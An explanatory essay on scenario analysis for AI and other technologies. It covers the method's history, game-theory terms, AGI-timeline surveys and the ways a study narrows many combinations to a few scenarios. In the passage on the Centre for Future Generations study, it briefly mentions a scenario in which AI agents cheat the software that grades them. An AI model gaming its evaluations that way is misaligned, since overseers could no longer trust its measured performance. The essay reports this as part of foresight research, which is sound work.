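# Scenario analysis of AI and other transformative technologies: building futures and testing them against incentives

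## What technology scenarios are and where the methods came from

Scenario analysis is a family of methods for thinking about a future that nobody can predict well. Analysts write several accounts of how events could unfold, each detailed enough to reason about, and use the set to prepare for surprises or test a plan. US military planners took up these methods in the 1950s, large companies in the late 1960s, and climate scientists around 1990. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use them too.

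A scenario describes one possible future and how it comes about, and its author does not claim it is the most likely one. The trajectory is the sequence of events and causes that leads from the present to that future. A driver is a factor that strongly affects the outcome, as the price of fuel does for an airline. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how probable each outcome is.

Some scholars define scenarios more strictly. In *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, Crawford uses a definition that Spaniol and Rowland drew from the many existing ones. It says that a scenario is a plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, and that it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A single story would not qualify, because readers would have nothing to compare it with.

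### One question, answered twice

A forecaster might be asked when AI will automate AI research, meaning that AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments that improve AI, with no human researcher involved. To use made-up figures, the answer might be a 25 per cent chance by the end of 2028, 50 per cent by the end of 2031 and 80 per cent by 2040. Other people can later score that forecast against events, but they can't learn from it why the date falls where it does or what else is happening in the world when it arrives.

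A scenario writer would begin with drivers, such as how far progress depends on scarce computing power and how governments react to accidents. In one story, better ideas make up for the shortage of chips. AI systems take over the programming and then the choice of experiments, each generation speeds up work on the next, and within a year or so the human staff only set goals. In another, the systems write nearly all the code, but experiments have to wait for chips, people still decide which ones to run, and automation spreads gradually over a decade. In a third, the systems are capable, but after a serious accident governments require a licence for research without human supervision, and companies hold back systems they could have used.

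The main reason to write these stories down is that two of them could share a date and still require quite different preparations. The forecaster's percentages cover all three stories together and don't distinguish between them. But someone deciding how much to spend on preparation this year needs to know whether the fast story has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening, and that can't be worked out from the story.

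The classic complaint against relying on forecasts alone comes from Pierre Wack, who ran scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, conceded that forecasts are often reasonably accurate, but he thought this accuracy made them dangerous, because they work as long as tomorrow resembles today and managers come to trust them just before the change that matters. He gave the example of five prominent forecasters whose median prediction, in the summer of 1981, was that American output would grow by 2.1 per cent the next year, but it fell by 1.8 per cent.

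Scenarios also differ in the question they are meant to answer. Crawford lists eight earlier attempts to classify them, of which the most useful is by Börjeson and colleagues in 2006. Predictive scenarios describe what will probably happen, often under some condition, such as how much faster research will go if a laboratory doubles its computing budget. Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, as the three stories above do. The writer of a normative scenario starts from a result that somebody wants and works out how to reach it. For example, the writer might start from a world in 2040 in which AI does the research and outside inspectors can check it, and ask what would have to be in place by 2030. Much pointless argument about scenarios comes from readers who judge an exploratory story as if it were a prediction, or who mistake a normative one for a description of where things are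 heading.

### From nuclear war to the boardroom

Herman Kahn was a physicist at RAND, the think tank that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War. He had to think about a war between two nuclear powers, which had never happened, so he had no past cases to extrapolate from. Instead, he wrote plausible stories. *Has Futurism Failed?* (Rejeski and Olson, 2006) describes them as a way to draw out military planners' assumptions and confront the planners with where their decisions might lead. Kahn thus gave planners a way to examine a plan in detail when statistics couldn't help. His book *On Thermonuclear War* appeared in 1960.

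Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the approach to companies. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) uses archival records to trace this move into business. In December 1969 Hudson began a study of the future "corporate environment", and Shell was one of the paying participants. Corporate planners were receptive because they already distrusted their own forecasts, which relied on recent economic data and did not account for social or political upheaval. General Electric had run a similar experiment before Shell, in 1967, and *Scenario Thinking* (MacKay and McKiernan, 2018) describes early British work on scenarios in public policy that many histories omit. The usual account, in which the methods passed directly from Kahn to Shell, is therefore too simple.

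### What Shell's planners wrote before the oil shock

Shell nevertheless made scenarios famous. The documents support some of the popular account, which is roughly that Wack's team foresaw the 1973 oil crisis, the managers listened, and Shell came through better than its rivals.

Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French subsidiary, crossed two uncertainties. Natural gas might be plentiful or scarce, and the French government might or might not open up its oil market. That gave four scenarios, and they were not much use. Combining obvious uncertainties, Wack found, produced only obvious strategies that contradicted one another. In 1971 he joined the central planning office in London, where he worked closely with Edward Newland, and the company tried scenarios alongside its existing planning system, which looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. The 1971 set had four members:

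- a surprise-free world, which Wack lifted almost whole from the old planning system so that managers would recognise their own views in it;
- a tripling of the tax that oil-producing states took, after a renegotiation due in 1975, with slower growth as a result;
- economic growth at half the expected rate, and weak demand for oil;
- a shift towards coal and nuclear energy.

This was a decent set of scenarios by the usual standards of scenario planning, but Wack recalled that top management's reaction was "So what!" He did not put this down to timidity, since these managers routinely bet between $5 million and $50 million on a single exploration project. For those bets they had geology to reason with, while the scenarios gave them raw uncertainty and nothing to apply their judgement to.

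The next set of scenarios made two lasting improvements. The first was to separate what was uncertain from what was already on its way, which Wack called predetermined elements. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, you know that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. The second was to study the main actors one at a time and ask what each would do in its own interest. Wack's example was Iran, where the industry would find more oil than it pumped for about five years, then less than it pumped for the next five. The number of years that Iran's reserves would last at the current rate of pumping therefore fell quickly in all four scenarios. A government in that position does better to stop expanding production and raise the price. So a price rise, which had looked like one uncertainty among many, began to look like a consequence of the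 producers' own position.

Shell's planners were right about the direction and cause of the oil price rise, but roughly two years late on the date and far too low on the price, which was still a good deal better than an extrapolation of the 1960s would have done. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the scenario books in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022). According to him, the planners could not conceive in January 1971 of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, they had a scenario called "Energy Crisis" in which the price rose to $6.15, the highest in the book. The actual price went from around $2.50 to $11 within weeks, according to Shell's booklet on forty years of scenarios (Shell, 2013). Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, uses Wack's papers and British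 government archives to show that Wack expected the break around a 1975 meeting of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

Accounts conflict over what Shell did with the warning. Shell credits the scenarios with gains in the billions of dollars, because it sold refineries and other installations or decided not to replace them. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) says managers ignored the first scenarios because too few senior people had helped make them. It also says one of those scenarios anticipated a tripling of the oil price, whereas in Wack's own account the producers' tax tripled. Rejeski and Olson repeat the claim that Shell diversified its sources of supply before the embargo. The investment that Jefferson can trace to the scenario work went badly. The planners had argued that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell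 paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, a maker of nuclear reactors. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor at a profit, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981.

Fosbrook goes further and argues that business journalists and publishers built up Wack's reputation afterwards, and that any direct link between the scenarios and Shell's financial success is questionable. Two former Shell planners, Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, partly agree. They wrote in Harvard Business Review (2013) that the method had never really been about prediction. Turnbull accepts much of this criticism, but notes that Wack's papers do show an effect on the company. That effect was partly political. Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries, and a report of May 1973 urged those governments to act, setting out a single crisis scenario that its writers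 admitted was extreme. One of the proposed remedies was saving energy. Shell hoped that lower demand for oil would reduce the producers' power and so weaken the case for nationalising the industry.

The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), reads Shell's scenarios as instruments of influence. Kahn's 1967 exercise, in which Wack and Newland took part, had produced two worlds. One was an orderly world of free trade in which multinational companies flourished, which Shell's planners renamed the Belle Epoque. The other was a "world of internal contradictions", full of protectionism and state control, in which the big oil companies withered. An oil company would want governments to prefer the first. Jefferson's memories complicate Andersson's reading. He writes that when the two worlds reappeared in a 1974 scenario book, most of the team thought the Belle Epoque unrealistic,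 and only Wack and Newland took it seriously.

### The French school and the climate scenarios

In the 1950s the French philosopher and civil servant Gaston Berger developed an approach he called *la prospective*. He held that people make the future by their decisions, so a study of it should start by openly stating what they want. Michel Godet later turned this approach into a set of procedures, which he published in English in 1987 as *Scenarios and Strategic Management*. An analyst fills in one table showing which variables influence which others, and another showing what each actor wants and how it can put pressure on the rest. Crawford classes the school as preference-based, in contrast to Wack's plausibility-based approach and a third approach based on probabilities. Godet wanted organisations to bring about the changes they wanted, as well as react to change and prepare for it. A ministry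 that can order power stations has more reason to think this way than an oil company facing OPEC, but the method does not by itself show whether an organisation has that kind of control.

Climate researchers combined storytelling with computer models. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, traces today's global scenarios directly to studies from the 1970s, when people feared that natural resources would run out. Some of those studies were large mathematical simulations, and others, including one by Kahn, were speculative narratives. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000) used both. It set out four storylines about population, trade and technology, which six modelling teams turned into 40 sets of figures for emissions up to 2100. Because several teams worked from the same storyline, readers could see how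 much of the variation in the figures came from the storyline and how much from the choice of model. The report assigned no probabilities to the 40 scenarios, and critics immediately attacked that decision.

All of those scenarios left out new policies to limit climate change. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which researchers developed during the 2010s, also describe societies without climate policy, but modellers then add a climate target to each one and calculate whether that society could meet it, and at what cost. The five pathways include a cooperative, low-consumption world, one of regional rivalry and one of rapid growth on fossil fuels. In the world of regional rivalry, modellers found no way to reach the strictest target in the original exercise. The method separates what a policymaker can decide from the conditions she has to take as given, and this result shows that those conditions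 can rule out some of her options.

### Payoff, best reply and equilibrium

Wack's argument about Iran was informal game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Three terms from game theory are enough to make the argument exact, and a small example will introduce them.

Two cafés face each other across a street, and each owner must decide whether to open on Sundays. Opening brings in few new customers, mostly takes trade from the café opposite, and costs a day's wages. The weekly profits, in hundreds of pounds, are these:

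| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays closed** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A opens** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

A payoff is what an outcome is worth to an actor by that actor's own standard. Here it is profit, but an owner who values a free Sunday would have different payoffs, which would change the analysis. A best reply is the action that gives an actor the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B stays closed, A earns 12 by opening and 10 by staying closed. If B opens, A earns 8 by opening and 6 by staying closed. Opening is A's best reply either way, and the same holds for B. In an equilibrium, every actor is playing a best reply, so none can do better by changing only its own action. The only equilibrium here is for both cafés to open and earn 8 each. Both owners would prefer that both cafés stay closed and earn 10 each, but neither owner can bring that about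 alone.

Incentives do not always determine a single outcome. If all other drivers keep left, each driver does best to keep left, and the same is true of keeping right. Both are equilibria, and the payoffs do not determine which one a country ends up with. The actors or the analyst may also misjudge the actors' interests.

The table has the same shape as Wack's grid of French gas futures, but the resemblance is misleading. A scenario writer could turn the four cells into well-made stories and invite the owners to pick the one they like, but three of those outcomes would last only until one owner noticed that she could earn more by changing her decision.

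Practitioners have treated scenarios in each of the ways that conflict in this example. In 2008 Shell published two scenarios for the world's energy system: Scramble, in which governments look after their own supplies until it is too late, and Blueprints, in which coalitions form and speed up the move to cleaner energy. Its leaders then publicly supported Blueprints, treating the scenarios as a choice. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a method they helped develop, in which managers first write down the unstated assumptions behind their strategy and then work through plausible worlds where those assumptions fail. Fazer, a Finnish food company, listed 15 such assumptions and ended up examining a future in which climate change ruins the crops it buys. Fazer cannot choose or reject that future, only prepare for it. Wack,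 by contrast, worked out what a government would do from what it stood to gain when he analysed Iran. So before anyone can judge a set of futures, they have to settle whether its scenarios are meant to be chosen between, prepared for, or derived from what the actors in them will do.

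## Setting the question, the time span and the baseline

Before writing a scenario, an analyst has to know who will use it and what they have to decide. A college that trains teachers and an army that buys drones might agree about how fast AI will improve and still need quite different studies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report aimed mainly at US officials, that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance tells someone little about whether any policy would change that chance. So the question should be about a decision the user can make. The college, for example, should ask how many maths teachers to train each year from 2028 rather than what AI will do to schools.

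Language models drafted most of the RAND report under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised the text and say they verified every citation. The report usefully explains what people mean by the arrival of advanced AI, but some of its statements about survey results don't match the survey.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters run together when they date its arrival:

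- capability: a system that can do the work exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it;
- deployment: widely used products or working practices include that capability;
- transformation: AI begins to have a measurable, large-scale effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists mostly forecast how it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

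Nobody knows how long the gaps between these events will be. Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment.

Economists seem to expect a sizeable gap between what AI can do and how much it changes employment. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists and others, which asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI completes years of research in days. In that scenario, the economists expected 59.3 per cent of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030, down from about 61.9 per cent now. That would be a historic fall, though most working-age Americans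 would still be in the labour force.

In other groups the argument is more about capability. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Of the staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. But people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

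The right target depends on the decision. A security agency should watch capability, because a dangerous system can do damage before many people use it. An education ministry can usually wait for evidence from the labour market. Some regulators prefer to use training compute, which is easier to observe, but it is a crude guide to what a system can do and companies can design around a limit. The choice of target affects the resulting advice. In policy exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with their definition of AGI and the time they thought they had.

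### How far a definition moves the date

The survey behind many of these dates is by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts were:

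| | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| **Every task** | 2027 | 2047 |
| **Every occupation** | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the even-odds dates is odd, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ. Respondents may have pictured different events. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the one about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

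Sarma and colleagues report the dates correctly, but they explain the later one by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so both dates are about capability, and the 69 years between them can't measure how long deployment takes. Elsewhere they mistakenly define the task question's threshold as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar that comes from an older survey.

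The form of the question also affects the forecast. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. For the task question, answers in the first format implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for answers in the second.

The gap narrowed but did not close in the next round of the survey, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the even-odds date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, and that the organisers still could not explain the difference.

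Small changes to a threshold can matter as much as the choice between tasks and occupations. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave AI an even chance of being able to automate 90 per cent of human tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50. A looser definition can put the date in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, defined as any system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, so I would not put weight on the exact percentage.

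Readers rarely see this spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that the task dates have circulated far more widely than the much later occupation dates. A scenario team that uses the better-known task date also adopts the definition behind it, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to first write the threshold as a test that an outsider could apply, then look for forecasts that match it.

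### Where to stop the clock

The end date should follow from the decision. If the teachers' college changes its intake in 2028 and the first students graduate in 2032, a study that ends in 2030 can't show whether the change helped. But a later end date also adds uncertainty. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, divide the future into the next five years, the ten years after that, and everything later, with a wider range of outcomes in each period. They don't assume that even the near term is predictable, and ask whether someone who knew about the atomic bomb in 1943 could have foreseen the Cold War.

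An analyst can also measure time from an event. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years after machines could do every task. The median answers were 10 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. A scenario covering those first two years stays useful if the event happens a decade late. Budgets need calendar years, however, so a study may have to measure time both ways.

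### The case for a simple baseline

A baseline is the reference scenario, and an analyst describes the other scenarios by how they differ from it. In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that it is often more useful to choose a baseline whose consequences and simple variations are easy to work out than to choose the most probable future. He grants that a likely baseline is convenient in one way, because variations on it may have similar probabilities to one another.

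His main example is war. A major war may well be likely at some point in the next century, but an analyst may do better to start with a baseline that has none. She can then add a war between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan, and see what each one changes. If she builds the India–Pakistan war into the baseline because it is more likely than not, she has to account for it in every other scenario. In a scenario about a new battery, for example, she would have to decide which factories had survived.

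Economists do the same with competitive markets. Hanson says they often start from a market where supply and demand analysis works well, more because they know how to calculate what happens when supply or demand shifts than because they think most markets are like that. Hanson's book on brain emulations, computer copies of particular human brains, uses this kind of baseline. The climate pathways that leave out climate policy serve as similar baselines.

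A scenario should be useful as well as simple. A world in which an asteroid has killed everyone is easy to forecast, but the forecast is useless. Hanson would fix some features of a scenario because they are central to the question, others because the alternatives are far less likely, and the rest for convenience. He compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. The keys are probably somewhere else, but the lit area is a good place from which to plan a search of the dark.

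Replacing likely values in a baseline with simpler ones makes it a much worse forecast, but a baseline that fixes many uncertain features is a poor forecast anyway. Suppose a baseline fixes ten independent features of the next twenty years, and each has an 80 per cent chance of taking its likelier value. The chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so even the most probable baseline will be wrong about nine times in ten. If the analyst replaces three of those values with simpler ones that have a 20 per cent chance each, the probability falls to about 0.17 per cent, which is 64 times lower.

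### Misread baselines and missing catastrophes

Readers may nevertheless take a simple baseline for a forecast, and something like this has happened to the survey's best-known date. Respondents gave 2047 on the assumption that nothing seriously disrupted science, which made the question easier to answer. Grace and colleagues state this condition in their abstract, but Sarma and colleagues repeat the date in their summary without it, so it looks like an unconditional prediction.

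Analysts can reduce the risk by naming a baseline after its assumption ("the no-war case" rather than "the reference case") and attaching the condition to every figure. They can also say how likely they think the baseline is. I doubt that any of this fully works, because a date is easier to remember than its conditions. But readers are even more likely to make the same mistake with a baseline chosen for being probable.

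Rare, extreme events are a harder problem. Readers who commented on Hanson's post worried about "fat tails" (extreme outcomes that are much more common than a bell curve would suggest) and "black swans" (shocks that nobody had listed). Suppose a plan loses 1 unit in 98 per cent of futures and 100 units in the other 2 per cent. The average loss is 2.98 units, and about two-thirds of it comes from the rare futures that a simple baseline leaves out.

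Hanson's method deals with disasters that somebody has thought of by adding them as variations. An analyst can reserve a place in the set for an event chosen for the harm it would do, however unlikely it is. This doesn't help with events nobody has thought of, but a more realistic baseline wouldn't either. One commenter made roughly this point, saying that the problem was less the idealisation than the incomplete list of alternatives.

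Analysts still have to write the variations. Sarma and colleagues assume that AI investment and progress will largely continue. They name several things that could stop it, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash, but say they do not develop that scenario in detail. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre would need it. Some variations also differ greatly from the baseline. A competitive market is a convenient baseline, but if three companies control most of the supply and watch each other closely, supply and demand curves may leave out the behaviour that matters most.

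### An atomic bomb in the early 1930s

A study can specify its technology carefully but leave out too much about the society that receives it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen argue this with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. In actual history, the physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938. The United States then built the bomb during the Second World War, used it on two cities in August 1945, and entered an arms race with the Soviet Union.

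If the science had been ready in the early 1930s, the bomb would have become possible during a worldwide depression, when extremist movements were gaining ground and the League of Nations could not restrain aggressors. Germany might have made the bomb part of its rearmament, and Japan might have wanted it to dominate its region. The first wars might have been short and devastating, or fear of the weapon might have prevented a larger war. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know which, and they accept that counterfactual history offers no direct evidence. They argue that the same device could have led to very different decades, and that nobody could have predicted which to expect from a description of the device.

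They therefore recommend writing two sets of scenarios, one for the technology and one for the setting, and "injecting" each technology scenario into several settings. In their example, software that groups research papers by subject could suggest collaborations between distant fields. It might be valuable in universities that are already reducing the barriers between departments, but would do little in those that keep them.

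A weakness of the comparison is that the date and the society are not independent. The United States paid for the bomb when it did in large part because of the war. Anyone who moves the bomb to 1932 has to explain which government would have funded it during a depression. Still, the example is a useful check on Hanson. An analyst in 1935 who chose a baseline without a major war would have left out the event that shaped the bomb's first use. That baseline could have been a sensible starting point, but only if she had then added the war.

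### A brief for an imagined study

The brief below shows how the choices above could be made for one decision in an invented country that is home to two leading AI companies. Its baseline leaves out the plan being tested, so that readers can see the plan's effect by comparing outcomes with and without it.

| Item | What the study will assume or do |
|---|---|
| Decision | By June 2027 the science ministry must decide whether to recruit 200 inspectors for AI laboratories. Training takes three years. |
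| Question | If AI systems take over AI research, what would inspectors need to be able to check, and how soon? |
| Time span | January 2027 to December 2036, which covers about six years of inspectors' work. Each scenario also follows events for two years after a company crosses the threshold, even if that runs past 2036. |
| Threshold | For six months, AI systems at one company choose, run and interpret the experiments that improve its models, and no human researcher changes the plan. This is a capability threshold, because such a system could do harm before anyone sells it. |
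| Later dates to record | Deployment: most leading companies work this way. Transformation: national productivity grows by more than 4 per cent a year for two years running. |
| Baseline | No war between major powers, no financial crash, no new AI laws, several competing companies, and no inspectors. The authors chose these assumptions because they are easy to vary and do not claim that this future is the likeliest. |
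| Variations | A blockade cuts off advanced chips; AI investment collapses; one company buys its main rivals; a hostile state steals a model. The theft is there for the damage it could do, whatever its probability. |
| Settings | In one, governments share accident reports and admit each other's inspectors. In another, they treat AI laboratories as military sites. The authors place the threshold in both. |
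| Reporting | Every date appears with its threshold and its baseline. |

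## Reducing many possible combinations to a few scenarios

The imagined science ministry, deciding whether to recruit AI inspectors, has four variations: a chip blockade, a collapse in investment, a merger of rival companies and a stolen model. Each might or might not happen, and there are two political settings, which makes 2⁴ × 2 = 32 combinations. A small team can write perhaps five of them well, and officials won't read many more. How the team chooses which 27 to drop can affect the ministry's conclusions as much as anything the team later writes.

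Planners mostly use one of three procedures. They pick two drivers and build the scenarios around them, list every combination and discard the unsuitable ones, or score how the drivers affect one another and keep the combinations that are internally consistent.

### Two axes and four stories

The usual workshop starts with a long list of uncertainties. Participants rank them by how much they matter to the decision and how uncertain they are, then keep the top two. They give each one two contrasting outcomes and draw the pair as crossing axes, which produces four quadrants. They then name each quadrant and write a story about how the world got there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, attributes the narrow focus partly to the limited number of factors a meeting has time to discuss.

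For the inspectors, one axis might be whether AI research is automated quickly or slowly, and the other whether governments share accident reports or keep them secret. A group can write the four stories in a day or two without having to defend any probabilities, and people outside the group can remember them. Any two of the stories differ on at least one driver that the group thought important, but this was also true of Wack's French grid, which was unhelpful.

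The method works less well when the two axes move together. Take the speed of AI progress and how widely firms use AI, and suppose each is equally likely to turn out high or low. If they were independent, each quadrant would have a 25 per cent chance. But better systems are more useful, so suppose firms use AI widely in 90 per cent of the futures with fast progress and in 10 per cent of those with slow progress. The chances are then:

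| | Wide use | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | 45% | 5% |
| **Slow progress** | 5% | 45% |

Half of the scenarios now have a combined probability of one tenth. The two likely ones differ only in whether there is more AI or less, and the group could have used the other two to explore a driver it left out, such as a war or a theft.

The unlikely quadrants are still useful for separating the effects of the two drivers. If a plan works in the world of slow progress and limited use but fails in the world of fast progress and wide use, the planner can't tell which change made it fail without a scenario in which only one of them happens. When the axes are correlated, she must either fill half her set with improbable scenarios or give up seeing what each driver does. It helps to choose axes that are less closely linked or, when that isn't possible, to say roughly how likely each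 quadrant is.

A grid can have more than two values on each side. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, uses a nine-cell grid that combines three dates for AGI (about five years away, about twenty, or no time soon) with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. The group uses it to show why drivers need to be studied together. If safety turns out to be easy, AGI in five years could be better than AGI in twenty, because the benefits come sooner. Analysts who consider timing separately from safety would miss this, and might prefer the later date.

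Researchers often consider each driver separately because the number of combinations grows quickly as drivers are added. Hua and Belfield studied how well European competition law would work under different AI developments, using drivers that combine in 486 ways. According to Convergence Analysis, they mostly assessed the law against one driver at a time. Convergence Analysis estimates that people can reason through every combination by hand for at most about four to six drivers.

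### Nine drivers and 512 combinations

Morphological analysis can handle more drivers. Analysts list the possible values of each driver, form every combination, and remove those that can't occur. They can do this by testing small groups of values instead of reading every combination. If two values can't go together, they can remove every combination that contains both. Nine yes-or-no drivers make 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values, few enough for a team to discuss in a couple of days.

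The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method for a 2025 study of advanced AI. Its staff started with 25 candidate drivers, chosen because a change in any of them could alter a major decision, such as where to invest billions. They then looked for drivers in the middle of the causal chain. Public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan went out as upstream causes that act mainly through other drivers, and job losses went out as a downstream effect. The aim was to keep drivers that were as independent of one another as possible. Nine remained, each of which either happens or doesn't:

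| Driver | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI reliably does routine mental tasks of more than five steps on its own |
| Automated AI research | AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster |
| Guardrails | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A method exists to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer judge its work |
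| Narrow US lead | The top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all the others |
| Open-weight models | Anyone can download a model that took more than 10²⁷ calculations to train |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments run huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| Safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits on the most powerful models |

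The team then stated four combinations that it would exclude:

- no automated research, with no scalable alignment;
- a clear front-runner, with a narrow US lead and no safety agreement;
- open-weight models, with no guardrails;
- US–China rivalry, with no automated research.

These rules allow five of the eight combinations of automated research, alignment and rivalry: all four with automated research, and the one without it that has alignment and no rivalry. They also allow seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, lead and agreement, and three of the four combinations of open weights and guardrails. No rule involves useful agents, so both values remain. That leaves 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

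The rules removed 302 combinations and left 210, still far too many to write. Staff sorted these into about ten groups through discussion. They asked which kinds of world the set had to include, and whether changing one driver within a group would alter what a policymaker should do. The rules shortened the list by a factor of about 2.4, and the grouping by a further factor of about 21. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that people disagree about what is plausible or relevant, and that grouping lost some of the finer variations.

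The rules are mostly judgements too. Only the rule about the front-runner depends on a claimed contradiction between drivers, and by itself it would remove just 64 combinations. The rule about rivalry is based on the theory that governments won't treat AI as a race until AI speeds up its own development. That is questionable, because a government could start spending once it expects this to happen. The other two rules drop worlds that the team thought less relevant to policy.

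### What the exclusion rules removed by accident

The front-runner rule also removes a world that someone might want to examine, in which a Chinese company is two years ahead. That world has a clear front-runner, and the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one because it is behind. Both answers are "yes", and the rule deletes that combination unless there is a safety agreement. The combination is contradictory when the front-runner is American, because a US company at least a year ahead of everyone can't have a lead over China of under a year. If "narrow lead" is instead read as requiring the Americans to be ahead, a Chinese front-runner gets the same "no" as a runaway American lead, and the grid can't distinguish the two. The explanation accompanying the rule adds to the confusion by describing the narrow lead as one of at least a year.

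The rule on open-weight models seems to be reversed. The Centre for Future Generations says it wanted to keep worlds where people misuse such models, because those matter more for policy. But the pair it lists for removal is open-weight models with failed guardrails, where one would expect the misuse. Reversing the rule would still leave 210 combinations, though not the same set.

The alignment rule has a subtler problem. Its stated reason is that alignment matters less if AI never becomes very capable. That would justify merging the two alignment values in those worlds, but the team deleted one of them, so on paper alignment is solved in every remaining slow-progress world.

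None of this necessarily damaged the finished scenarios, because the writers didn't stick to the rules. The published version, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), describes a plateau in which alignment isn't solved and AI agents cheat the software that grades them. In one ending of that scenario, criminals use an open-weight model after its safeguards fail. Comments from a panel of 20 outside experts also changed the set. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, and reviewers persuaded the team to add a version in which the powers stay hostile for years without fighting. Strong open models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek prompted another new ending.

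The study ended with five scenarios: a plateau, dominance by a few companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid take-off. Each has two endings. Özcan and colleagues then placed the scenarios on two axes, speed of progress and concentration of development, but warned that neither is precisely defined. The result is close to the workshop grid, even though the analysis used nine drivers. This is a reasonable way to present the scenarios, as long as readers don't think the two axes generated them.

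### Two rounds of British scenarios

British officials took a similar route at greater speed, because they had to feed into an AI summit in November 2023. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) started from 27 uncertainties, which the team clustered into five drivers with two extreme outcomes each. It called these extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to get the list down. Five two-ended drivers give 32 combinations. Testing each outcome against every other cut them to 13, and a vote among experts helped pick the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. The writers then brought back some detail by scoring every scenario from 1 to 5 on each driver:

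| | Open access | Safety | Capability | Cooperation between countries | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

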